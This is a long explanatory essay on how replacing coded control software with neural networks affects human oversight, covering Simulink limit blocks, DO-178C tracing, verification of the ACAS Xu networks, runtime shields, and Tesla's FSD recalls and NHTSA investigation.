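ECMWF is now trying to forecast without the physics-based estimate of the current weather. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a learned system that produces a forecast directly from satellite and station measurements. Forecasters could still check such a system's output for conservation and balance. But unless someone kept running the physical model, they would lose an independent estimate of the current atmosphere to compare it with.

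## Control software: written limits, traced requirements and formal proofs

A chemist can check bond lengths in AlphaFold's output because nature fixes them, but the limits in control software usually come from engineers. They decide how much current a motor may draw or how fast a valve may move, and write those limits into the controller. If a network replaces the part of the program that contained such a limit, the limit is lost unless someone adds it again, because the laws of physics don't determine it.

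### Limits drawn as blocks

Engineers often design controllers in Simulink, a program in which they draw a controller as a diagram of connected blocks. Each block does a small calculation on a signal. If *u* is the signal coming in and *y* the signal going out, three common blocks work like this:

$$\text{saturation:} \quad y = \min(u_{\max},\, \max(u_{\min},\, u))$$

$$\text{rate limiter:} \quad |y_t - y_{t-1}| \le R\,\Delta t$$

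$$\text{dead zone:} \quad y = 0 \;\text{ whenever }\; |u| \le d$$

A saturation block with limits of ±40 amperes turns a request for 55 amperes into 40. A rate limiter stops the signal from changing by more than *R* per second. A dead zone ignores small signals, so that sensor noise does not keep moving a valve. The layer that prevents negative rainfall in ECMWF's AIFS is a saturation with only a lower limit.

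*An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) uses the current in an electric motor as its example. In the conventional design, some blocks calculate a correction from the motor's equations, and saturation blocks keep the current within its limits. In the AI version, a single learned block replaces all of these blocks, while the rest of the diagram stays the same.

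Suppose the limit is 40 amperes. In the conventional design, an engineer can open the saturation block, read the number, change it to 35, and test that no higher request gets through. The learned block may also keep the current below 40, because its designers penalised higher currents during training. But the number is not written in any block, and nothing stops the network from exceeding it in situations that training did not cover.

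### Counting the blocks

To find out how common this is, Yusuf and Gaaloul collected 62 Simulink controllers from open-source projects, published examples and competitions, half of them traditional and half using AI. They checked each controller for a group of blocks that includes saturations, rate limiters and dead zones, along with a few others such as relays and friction models. These blocks appeared in 32.3% of the traditional controllers and 12.9% of the AI ones.

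Yusuf and Gaaloul also listed the blocks mentioned in 21 textbooks, papers and manuals on building controllers. Six of the 31 block types in the traditional literature were limit-type, compared with none of the 28 in the AI literature. The researchers conclude that AI designs move constraints out of the diagram and into training, where designers express them as penalties.

The averages hide large differences between types of controller:

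| Type of controller | Models | Models with limit-type blocks |
|---|---|---|
| PID (reacts to the error, its build-up and its rate of change) | 11 | 8 |
| Model-predictive (plans ahead with a model) | 6 | 0 |
| Linear-quadratic (fixed formula from an optimisation) | 4 | 1 |
| State-based (switches between modes) | 3 | 1 |
| Conditional logic (if-then rules) | 7 | 0 |
| Deep neural network | 3 | 2 |
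| Deep reinforcement learning (learns by trial and error) | 23 | 0 |
| Fuzzy logic (rules with degrees of truth) | 5 | 2 |

The low figure for AI comes entirely from the reinforcement-learning models. Half of the other eight AI controllers have limit-type blocks, a higher share than among the traditional controllers. The 23 reinforcement-learning models all use the same standard template, whatever machine they control, so they are closer to one observation than to 23.

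The model-predictive controllers show why a missing block does not always mean a missing constraint. A controller of this type repeatedly solves a problem like the following:

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \text{cost}(x_k, u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \quad u_{\min} \le u_k \le u_{\max}$$

Here *x* is the state of the machine, *u* is the command and *f* is the written world model. The last condition contains the limits, and the optimiser considers only plans that satisfy it. An engineer can read and change these limits as easily as those in a saturation block, but they are not included in a count of blocks. The if-then controllers can also express a limit as a comparison, which Yusuf and Gaaloul count under logic.

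The count could also have missed limits in the reinforcement-learning controllers, because the researchers recorded which types of block were present, not what they did. A limit could be in a custom code block, which all 23 models contain, or in a final layer that restricts the network's output. The models also aren't before-and-after pairs, in which a network replaced the control law of the same machine. The study therefore shows that a widely used template for learned control has no visible limits, but not how often engineers removed a limit when they switched to a network, or whether the limits had moved into training.

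In a survey, Yusuf and Gaaloul showed 13 practitioners screenshots of 12 of the controllers and asked how essential each group of blocks was. The practitioners rated the limit-type group at 3.1 out of 5 for AI controllers and 2.5 for traditional ones, the reverse of what the counts would suggest. They rated it at 3.2 for the survey's only reinforcement-learning model, which had no limit-type blocks. Yusuf and Gaaloul think the practitioners mistook blocks that reshape a signal for blocks that limit it. With 13 people and one such model, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a reviewer can believe in a constraint point that does not exist.

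An AI controller is easy to mistake for a traditional one because little of the diagram changes. Ports, connections and subsystems made up 68.8% of the blocks in traditional controllers and 72.0% in AI ones. Only five of the 13 practitioners recognised one neural-network controller, for a steam condenser, as AI.

### Tracing a requirement to the code

Aviation has a stricter way of checking that a limit is present. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), sorts software by how much harm a failure could do, from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety.

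Engineers start with written requirements, such as "the motor current shall not exceed 40 amperes". They link each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it, the code that implements that part, and the tests that check it. An auditor can also use these links to trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. A line with no such requirement may do something nobody asked for.

The engineers then measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that ran during the tests. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or leftover code. At level C, every statement must run at least once. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false, and at level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule that cuts the power if the current is above 40 amperes and the temperature is above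 90 °C, three tests are enough for level A: one with both conditions true, one with only the current too high, and one with only the temperature too high.

Neither method works on network weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. An auditor who sees 100% coverage of ordinary code can conclude that the tests reached everything the programmers wrote, but with a network the auditor may be able to conclude only that somebody ran it once.

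Tracing fails for a neural network because people cannot interpret its individual weights. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, says that source code traces to functional requirements but a detailed design developed by a machine does not. Even if a network always obeys the 40-ampere limit, nobody can identify which weights make it do so.

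Tracing can also miss a misunderstood requirement. The reactor program that left a catalyst valve open did what its programmers thought was required, so it could have passed all of these checks. Shaw argues that software engineers have never systematically worked out how their methods of assurance compare. Tracing and coverage still give reason to believe that a program contains nothing unexplained, and no established method gives the same assurance about a large network.

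### What the authorities accept instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), told a conference of aviation authorities that breaking requirements down into smaller ones may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour. EASA therefore asks for evidence about the data and the training, which it calls *learning assurance*. Applicants have to show that their data represents the system's operating conditions, that the model performs well on data it has not seen, and that small changes in the input do not disrupt its behaviour. They also have to monitor the system in service.

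Some tracing survives. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to document the whole process, so that an engineer can trace a deployed model back to the training run and data that produced it. This helps an investigator find out where a model came from, but it usually won't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual products. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, replaced a slower algorithm with a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to pilots. The function is at level D, because a bad suggestion does little harm and the pilot decides. Collins described the network, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA worries that the draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE focuses too much on how developers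 work. It would rather have measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to changes in the input.

That standard has taken longer than planned. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. In December 2026 the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The first edition will cover only levels C and below, and only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. It excludes reinforcement learning, so it could not be applied to any of the 23 template controllers in Yusuf and Gaaloul's study. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

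EASA has also said it will at first reject learned components at levels A and B. In June 2026 it published a proposed third edition of its guidance, the first to cover reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. It is separately preparing detailed specifications under the European Union's AI Act.

The car industry has moved in a similar direction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adapts ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate. It says that AI is too varied and changing too quickly to set detailed requirements that would keep the remaining risk acceptably low. Each manufacturer must instead argue, with evidence, that its own system is safe enough.

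The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, also rely on such arguments. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible tests, monitoring on the road and a data recorder. The automated driving must also be at least as good as a competent human driver's. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website about vehicle regulations, the Japanese co-chair explained that the drafts depended more on this kind of evidence than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

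These rules let regulators examine much that traditional software standards neglected, especially data and performance in service. But auditors who once checked lines of code must now mostly judge whether a manufacturer's argument is convincing.

### Collision avoidance, from rules to a table

Aircraft collision avoidance has gone through three designs, so it is possible to see what changed at each step. In TCAS II, the system that large airliners carry today, people wrote the logic. The program estimates how long two aircraft have until they are closest to each other:

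$$\text{time} \approx \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots are about 30 seconds from their closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS II's threshold for telling a pilot to climb or descend is 35 seconds, so it would give an instruction if it also calculated that the aircraft would pass too close vertically. The full logic has many more conditions, each with a stated purpose.

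In the early 1990s Nancy Leveson and colleagues wrote the requirements for TCAS II, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in a formal notation that aviation experts could review. Researchers could then use a program to search for situations that no rule covered or where two rules conflicted. Engineers could also correct a single rule. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. A later version of TCAS II improved the rule for reversing an instruction when the other aircraft is not following the instruction it was given.

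For its successor, ACAS X, designers wrote a model of how aircraft move and a set of costs, with a very high cost for a collision and lower ones for unnecessary alerts. A computer then worked out the best advice for each situation. In simplified form, the score of advice *a* in situation *s* is:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

This is the Bellman update with costs, *c*, instead of rewards, for a system that always gives the best advice. *P* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next. The scores go into a large table, and the aircraft looks up the advice with the lowest score.

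This step had already removed some oversight, although nothing in the table came from a neural network. An engineer can look up what the system will advise in any listed situation, but no written rule explains why. To change the advice, the engineer has to alter a cost or a probability, recompute the table, and check what else changed. But the costs show how many false alarms the designers would accept to prevent a collision. In TCAS II, that trade-off was spread across many thresholds.

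### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the system's table needed over 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. In an early prototype, 45 networks replaced the table and needed less than 3 megabytes. A network could sometimes do better than the table because it gives smooth answers between the table's entries.

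Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: carry on ("clear of conflict"), or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A separate network handles each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, with the time rounded to set values.

A program can check every entry in a finite table, but tests cannot cover every input to a network, because the inputs can take any value in a range. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that even that many cannot prove that a network never gives bad advice for inputs between those tested.

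### Proving properties of a network

They tried to restore the verification point with a mathematical proof. Each node in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Consider a tiny network with one input, *x*, and two such nodes:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

A program can prove that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1 by checking two cases. If *x* is positive, the second node outputs zero and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first node outputs zero and *y* equals −*x*, which is also at most 1. Each case involves only straight-line formulas, which computers handle easily.

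Verification is difficult because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of nodes (*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, 2018). Each ACAS Xu network has 300 nodes, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids most of this work. It searches for an input that breaks the property, and if it can rule out every input, the property holds. It temporarily allows a node's output to be wrong for its input, then repairs the mismatch, and it splits a node into two cases only after five repairs. It also calculates increasingly tight bounds on each node's input, and a node whose input can only be positive needs no split. Often, Reluplex split only about 10% of the nodes because the bounds made splitting the rest unnecessary.

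Earlier specialised tools had managed networks with only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. On eight simple questions about two of the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex answered each within 93 seconds. The best of five general-purpose solvers answered three in four hours. The researchers then tested ten more demanding properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
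| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks in each version | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
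| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

The completed runs took about ten days of computing in total, including 50 hours on a single network for one of the properties not shown.

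The second row shows how hard it is to write a good specification. When 35 networks failed the property, the researchers examined the cause and judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn, they may keep advising one even when the other aircraft is far away. The property was wrong, or at least too strict. Without the proof attempt, the researchers might not have noticed either the behaviour or the problem with their specification.

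The proofs also cover only the advice a network gives at one moment. They do not show that an aircraft following a series of such advice will avoid a collision, and they assume the sensor readings are correct. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions against rounding errors do not guarantee sound results. If engineers retrain a network, its weights change and they have to run the proofs again.

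### Verification tools since 2017

The tools have improved a great deal since then. Researchers have held an annual competition for them since 2020, and the ACAS Xu networks became a routine test. The leading programs now settle nearly all the standard questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. By 2022 the competition included an image classifier with more than 130 million weights. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, which have long been used for images.

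This improves oversight less than one might expect from the numbers. Checks on large image networks usually concern small changes to one picture, such as whether the label stays the same if every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. An engineer working with the ACAS Xu networks can write "the other aircraft is directly ahead" as a range of angles, but nobody can write "there is a pedestrian ahead" as a range of pixel values. Faster tools do not solve that problem, and verification remains strongest for small networks whose inputs have known meanings.

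### Shields and the Simplex design

Engineers who cannot verify a controller can verify a separate part that overrides it. A *shield* is a runtime check that engineers derive from a written safety rule and a model of the machine. Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse cart and chooses a new speed every half second. The rule is that the cart must never hit a stationary obstacle. The shield works as follows:

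1. A sensor measures the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle.
2. The network proposes a speed *v*.
3. The shield calculates how far the cart would travel if it kept that speed until the next decision and then braked as hard as it could.
4. If that distance is no more than *d*, the shield passes the proposal on. Otherwise it substitutes the highest speed that satisfies the rule.

The condition in the last two steps is:

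$$v\,\Delta t + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d$$

Here Δ*t* is the time between decisions and *b* is the braking strength. For simplicity, the formula assumes the cart reaches its new speed at once. If the shield accepts a speed, the cart will still have room to brake at the next decision. A cart that starts safe therefore stays safe, whatever the network proposes. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

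The *Simplex* design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, hands over control completely instead of correcting single actions. In *GURU*'s summary (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), an unverified high-performance controller runs the machine while a decision module monitors the machine's state. When the machine approaches the edge of its safe range, the module switches to a simpler, verified controller. In the warehouse, the simpler controller could be a short program that stops the cart. The learned controller takes over again once the cart is well inside its safe range. The commercial buildings used much the same idea when their learned controllers found no safe action and handed control back to the old rules.

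Both designs restore tracing and test coverage, because the shield, the decision module and the fallback are ordinary code. An auditor can trace the stopping rule to a requirement and test every branch. EASA lists runtime monitors among the methods it is exploring, but according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, neither EASA nor the FAA relaxes the certification requirements for a learned component just because it sits inside a larger conventional system.

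The check also has to be independent of the controller. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a learned model's own confidence cannot serve as this check, because the model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered.

### What a shield has to know

The shield's guarantee for the cart depends on all three of its numbers being correct. Suppose the nearest obstacle is 5 metres away and the brakes slow the cart by 1 metre per second every second. The rule then allows a speed of up to 2.7 metres per second. If a wet floor halves the braking, the cart needs about 8.6 metres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the obstacle even though the shield had approved its speed.

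Engineers can avoid this by assuming that the floor is always wet, which lowers the limit to 2.0 metres per second. On a dry floor, the cart then travels about a quarter more slowly than it needs to. A better measurement of the floor would reduce this capability penalty.

Slow decisions also force the cart to drive more slowly. If it could decide every twentieth of a second instead of every half second, its speed limit on a dry floor would rise from 2.7 to 3.1 metres per second. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, report that basic versions of robot controllers that use diffusion, the method AlphaFold 3 uses to place atoms, often make only one or two decisions per second. A shield that can act between the network's decisions avoids most of this loss of speed.

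Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018, found that learners with a shield mostly improved faster than those without one in small simulated tasks. This makes sense, since a learner that cannot crash spends more time on useful experience. It is harder to tell what the results imply for real systems, because the designers knew exactly how the simulated worlds worked, so the shield didn't have to allow for uncertain conditions such as wet floors.

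Grosvenor and colleagues report that their design, in which hand-written rules and validated physics programs check what learned models propose, "gives up nothing in accuracy". The system, built by their company, MSBAI, scored highest of five methods at estimating the risk of collisions in orbit. The other methods used different models, though, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. In a more direct test, the rules added useful knowledge as well as safety. Removing them from a system that sets up airflow simulations worsened the result by 13 percentage points on a measure of how well the simulation captured the thin layer of air along an aircraft's surface.

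These results show that a check can leave a machine's performance unchanged, or even improve it, when the rules are accurate. They don't show how a check affects performance in an environment that the machine's designers understand poorly. Measuring that would require running the same controller with and without the check in the real environment, and running it without the check may be too dangerous.

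The state of the world is often the hardest input for a shield to obtain. The cart's shield is designed on the assumption that a sensor reports the distance to every obstacle. The world model in guaranteed safe AI and the onboard layer that Waymo's driverless cars use to check the paths their networks propose depend on similar information on a larger scale. In traffic, a network usually has to detect a pedestrian before any rule can calculate the distance. If the network misses the pedestrian, the shield will treat the road as clear, even if its own logic is correct.

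## Self-driving cars: from coded rules to end-to-end networks

The shield on a warehouse cart uses only the distance to the nearest obstacle, but driving in traffic also requires knowing which way a cyclist is heading, what colour the light is and whose turn it is at a crossing. Engineers used to split this work into stages handled by separate programs, and people could inspect the output of each stage. Tesla has replaced most of the stages with a single network. Waymo, the leading operator of driverless taxis, now trains its networks in a similar way but has kept the output of some stages readable.

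### The modular stack

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a move from modular, rule-based pipelines to large driving models, which turn raw sensor input directly into driving actions. The older design, the *modular stack*, runs four programs in sequence. Perception finds the objects, lanes, signs and lights around the car. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns the plan into commands for the steering, motor and brakes.

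Perception was the first stage to become a neural network, because nobody could write good rules for recognising a pedestrian. But people still decided what one stage passed to the next and wrote much of the planning code by hand.

| Interface | What passes through it | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Perception to prediction | A list of objects, lanes, signs and lights | Compare the list with the video, or edit it and rerun the later stages |
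| Prediction to planning | Likely paths of other road users | Compare the paths with what the road users did |
| Planning to control | A path and speed for the next few seconds | Check the plan against traffic law, or set limits on it |
| Control to the car | Steering, motor and brake commands | Cap the commands and test how the car responds |

Suppose a car drives past a stop sign without stopping. An engineer can open the log and see whether the sign is on the list of objects. If it isn't, perception failed. If the sign is there but the plan doesn't include slowing down, planning failed. If the plan includes slowing down but the car doesn't slow, the engineer checks the control program and the brakes. The engineer can also add a stop sign to the list recorded on an ordinary drive and check that the planner produces a stop. The list is a binding intermediate because the planner gets information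 about the sign only through it.

A regulator can use the same interface to split a requirement, such as stopping at stop signs, into two parts. Perception must detect stop signs under stated conditions, and the planned speed must reach zero before the line whenever the list contains a stop sign for the car's lane. Engineers can test perception against labelled video, and an auditor can trace the planning rule to the code, as in aviation.

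The interfaces also lose information. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a programmer might have designed an early system to record a vehicle's type, speed and whether its turn signal was on. If the driver was looking over their shoulder, that information never reached the planner. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the newsletter that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

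Training the stages separately causes another problem. Let *o* be the output of perception, *θ* the weights of the perception network, *a* the driving command and *L* the error in the driving. In a modular stack, engineers usually adjust *θ* so that *o* matches labels that people have drawn on the images. In end-to-end training, the computer adjusts *θ* according to its effect on the driving:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial o}\,\frac{\partial o}{\partial \theta}$$

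The middle factor measures how much the command depends on each part of perception's output. It is nearly zero for a parked car far behind and large for a cyclist just ahead, so the network learns to be accurate about the things that affect the command. But the formula doesn't require *o* to remain a list of objects. Unless the engineers also train the network to match labels, *o* becomes another hidden state like MuZero's.

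### A rolling stop with a speed limit

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. In October 2020 it released a version with a function called "rolling stop", which let the car pass a stop sign without stopping. The recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists seven conditions for using it:

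1. The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, a crossing where every road has a stop sign.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The system detected no relevant moving cars near the crossing.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists.
6. Visibility was good enough.
7. Every road into the crossing had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

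If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The 5.6 mph limit is almost exactly 2.5 metres per second, which is probably the value the programmers used.

An outsider could use this list to assess the function and propose changes. By the braking formula for the warehouse cart, a car slowing by 5 metres per second every second would stop from this speed in about 0.6 metres once it began braking. Someone who thought the function too risky near schools could have asked for an eighth condition. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the function and its parameters. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to switch the function off, which it did through a software update to 53,822 cars. Tesla said it knew of no collisions that the function had caused. Its letter to owners, *Important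 Safety Recall*, explains how to confirm the change by checking the software version on the touchscreen.

This constraint point worked. Regulators knew the limit, objected to it, and got it removed within weeks. Everyone also knew what the update would change, because the function was named and clearly bounded.

Even without the rolling-stop function, the car could fail to stop at a sign, because perception could miss the sign or another part of the planner could get the stop wrong. In February 2023, a year after the function was removed, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the FSD Beta software. The faults Fortune (2023) lists include driving straight on from a turn-only lane and not coming to a complete stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, some of the car's manoeuvres could break local traffic laws.

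### Three hundred thousand lines of code

In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, broadcast a drive in a car running version 12 of the software. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, including code for roundabouts, and that version 12 had almost none of it. He said version 12 had no code for stopping at stop signs, slowing down for speed bumps or leaving room for cyclists, because Tesla had instead trained a network on video of people driving. The release notes quoted by the Tesla news site Teslarati are a little narrower, describing one end-to-end network that replaced the code for driving on city streets.

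During the broadcast, the car slowed at a stop sign, rolled over the line and kept going. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of drivers in Tesla's data stop completely. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. He also had to take over when the car started to move at a red light.

Tesla hasn't published how it trained the network to stop, but a simple version of imitation shows the difficulty. Suppose a network learns to predict the lowest speed *v* that a driver reaches at the sign, and training penalises the square of the error. The prediction with the smallest expected penalty is the average:

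$$v^* = \mathbb{E}[v_{\text{human}}] = 0.005 \times 0 + 0.995 \times 4 = 3.98 \text{ mph}$$

Here the drivers who don't stop roll through at 4 mph on average. If engineers select clips so that half show a full stop, the prediction falls only to 2 mph, which is still a rolling stop. To get it below 0.1 mph, more than 97.5% of the clips have to show full stops. The same kind of averaging blurred GraphCast's weather forecasts. A network that predicts a range of possible actions can avoid the averaging, but it would then have to learn which of two common habits to copy, stopping fully or rolling through.

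Tesla selected its clips. According to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), Musk told the people who graded the videos, many of whom worked in Buffalo, New York, to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". So people still decide how the car should behave at a stop sign, as Brooks argued in his reply to *The Bitter Lesson*, but they do it by choosing examples. At the time, according to Teslarati, US safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be free to copy human habits such as creeping past stop signs. A regulator who wanted to allow creeping at up to 3 mph could have asked Tesla to change one number in the old code. With the network, Tesla would have to find clips of people doing it, retrain, and measure what the car had learned.

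Measuring a behaviour this common is at least feasible. If a car fails to stop with probability *p* at each sign, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent approaches is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

This drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be fairly confident that the car misses fewer than one stop in 10,000, engineers therefore need about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Tesla's cars probably pass that many signs within minutes. But the result applies only to the version the engineers tested and to signs like the ones in the test. Retraining the network to stop may also change how it merges or turns. Halving the passed-pawn weight in the old Stockfish didn't change its evaluation of any position without passed pawns, but no similar limit applies to the effects of changing a driving network's training data.

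An average can also hide a failure that happens in the same place every time, as may have happened at a crossing in Maryland.

### What the regulator asked Tesla

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The opening summary, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and 58 reports, 14 of them about crashes, with 23 people injured. Six of the crashes happened after a car drove into an intersection against a red light. Some of these cars seem to have stopped completely, then set off while the light was still red. In other cases cars entered the oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines, or tried to turn into a road despite wrong-way signs.

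Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same crossing in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there but didn't describe the action in its summary. If the car followed coded rules, investigators could ask which condition had failed at Joppa and whether other crossings met the same description. A fix for a network could mean new training clips, a correction to the map or an exception for that location, and these differ in how much they would help at other crossings.

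FSD is a Level 2 system, which means that the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. NHTSA therefore wants to know whether the car gave drivers enough warning to step in. In December 2025, by which time it had 80 complaints and other reports, it sent Tesla a long list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For each crash, Tesla had to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include the following:

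- which lights, signs and lane markings the system detected, how it classified them, and whether it was right;
- whether what it detected conflicted with the map;
- what the car planned to do, including its target lane;
- what the car showed the driver about the lights, the signs and its own plans, and any warnings it gave;
- what the driver did with the wheel and pedals.

Most of these are quantities that one component passed to another in the older systems. The regulator is asking about perception and planning in its investigation of an end-to-end network, and Tesla can answer only where the network, or another program running alongside it, produces those quantities.

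The answers may also be harder to interpret. In a modular stack, if the log showed that the car classified the light as red and then drove through it, this would prove that perception had worked and planning had failed. In an end-to-end network, one part may produce the red light on the driver's screen while another produces the steering and speed, so the display doesn't prove that the driving part had detected a red light. NHTSA seems to have anticipated something like this, because it also asked Tesla to describe any "conflicts between system indications and planned driving responses".

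Tesla needed more time because in January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to read by hand, and it expected to process about ten incidents a week after that, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla first had to convert the cars' data and video into readable files, according to a February memo from NHTSA. In March NHTSA extended the deadline for records of tests and design changes to 13 April and agreed to limit them to "FSD (Supervised)". That limit excludes the releases that Tesla called FSD Beta, including the coded ones, and therefore excludes the records that would best show what changed with the rewrite.

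Later that month NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April to complete the crash timelines and provide written accounts of incidents where the data was missing. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) mentions a series of meetings about the traffic violations. It also reports that NHTSA had moved a different FSD investigation to a more advanced stage and extended it to about 3.2 million cars. The investigation into traffic violations appears to still be at its first stage, a preliminary evaluation.

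### Why the investigation does not settle the question

This evidence doesn't show that replacing the code with a network caused the violations. The coded version broke traffic rules too, and one fault, driving straight on from a turn-only lane, appears in both the 2023 recall and the 2025 investigation. The counts can't be compared because nearly eight times as many cars were involved in 2025, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles each version drove. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage. If it publishes those figures, people could compare rates for the later versions, but a fair comparison with the coded version would also need that version's records.

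The same caution applies to a fatal crash in New Jersey in July 2025, when a Tesla failed to stop at a stop sign and hit another car. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a report in which Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system was on. Tesla had redacted parts of the report, and the public part doesn't show why the car didn't stop or whether the system was FSD or Tesla's simpler Autopilot.

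The regulator could act more readily in 2022 than in 2025. In 2022 NHTSA discussed a speed and a list of conditions, and the remedy followed directly from that discussion. Five months after opening the 2025 investigation, it was still waiting for Tesla to reconstruct what had happened. Some of this difference would have existed even with coded software. Rolling stops were a deliberate feature that Tesla could describe at once, whereas running red lights is a failure, and failures take longer to explain in any system.

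In October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis, a fleet of about 1,000 cars, speed in school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) summarises the petition. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, a written speed cap would be an obvious remedy. Tesla could add one without giving up the network, since a saturation block can limit the output of any network that outputs a speed. But the cap would need a reliable signal that the car is in an active school zone, and that signal would have to be another intermediate value that people can read.

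### Tesla's reasons

Elluswamy gave Tesla's reasons in a long October 2025 post, which wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces. He acknowledged that modular systems can be easier to develop and debug at first, but thought they had three main problems.

One is that people find it hard to write down what they value. In his example, a large puddle blocks the car's lane and the visible part of the oncoming lane is empty. Most people would go round the puddle. A programmer would have to decide how big the puddle must be, how far ahead the road must be clear, and how these trade off against each other. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and thinks cars face them constantly.

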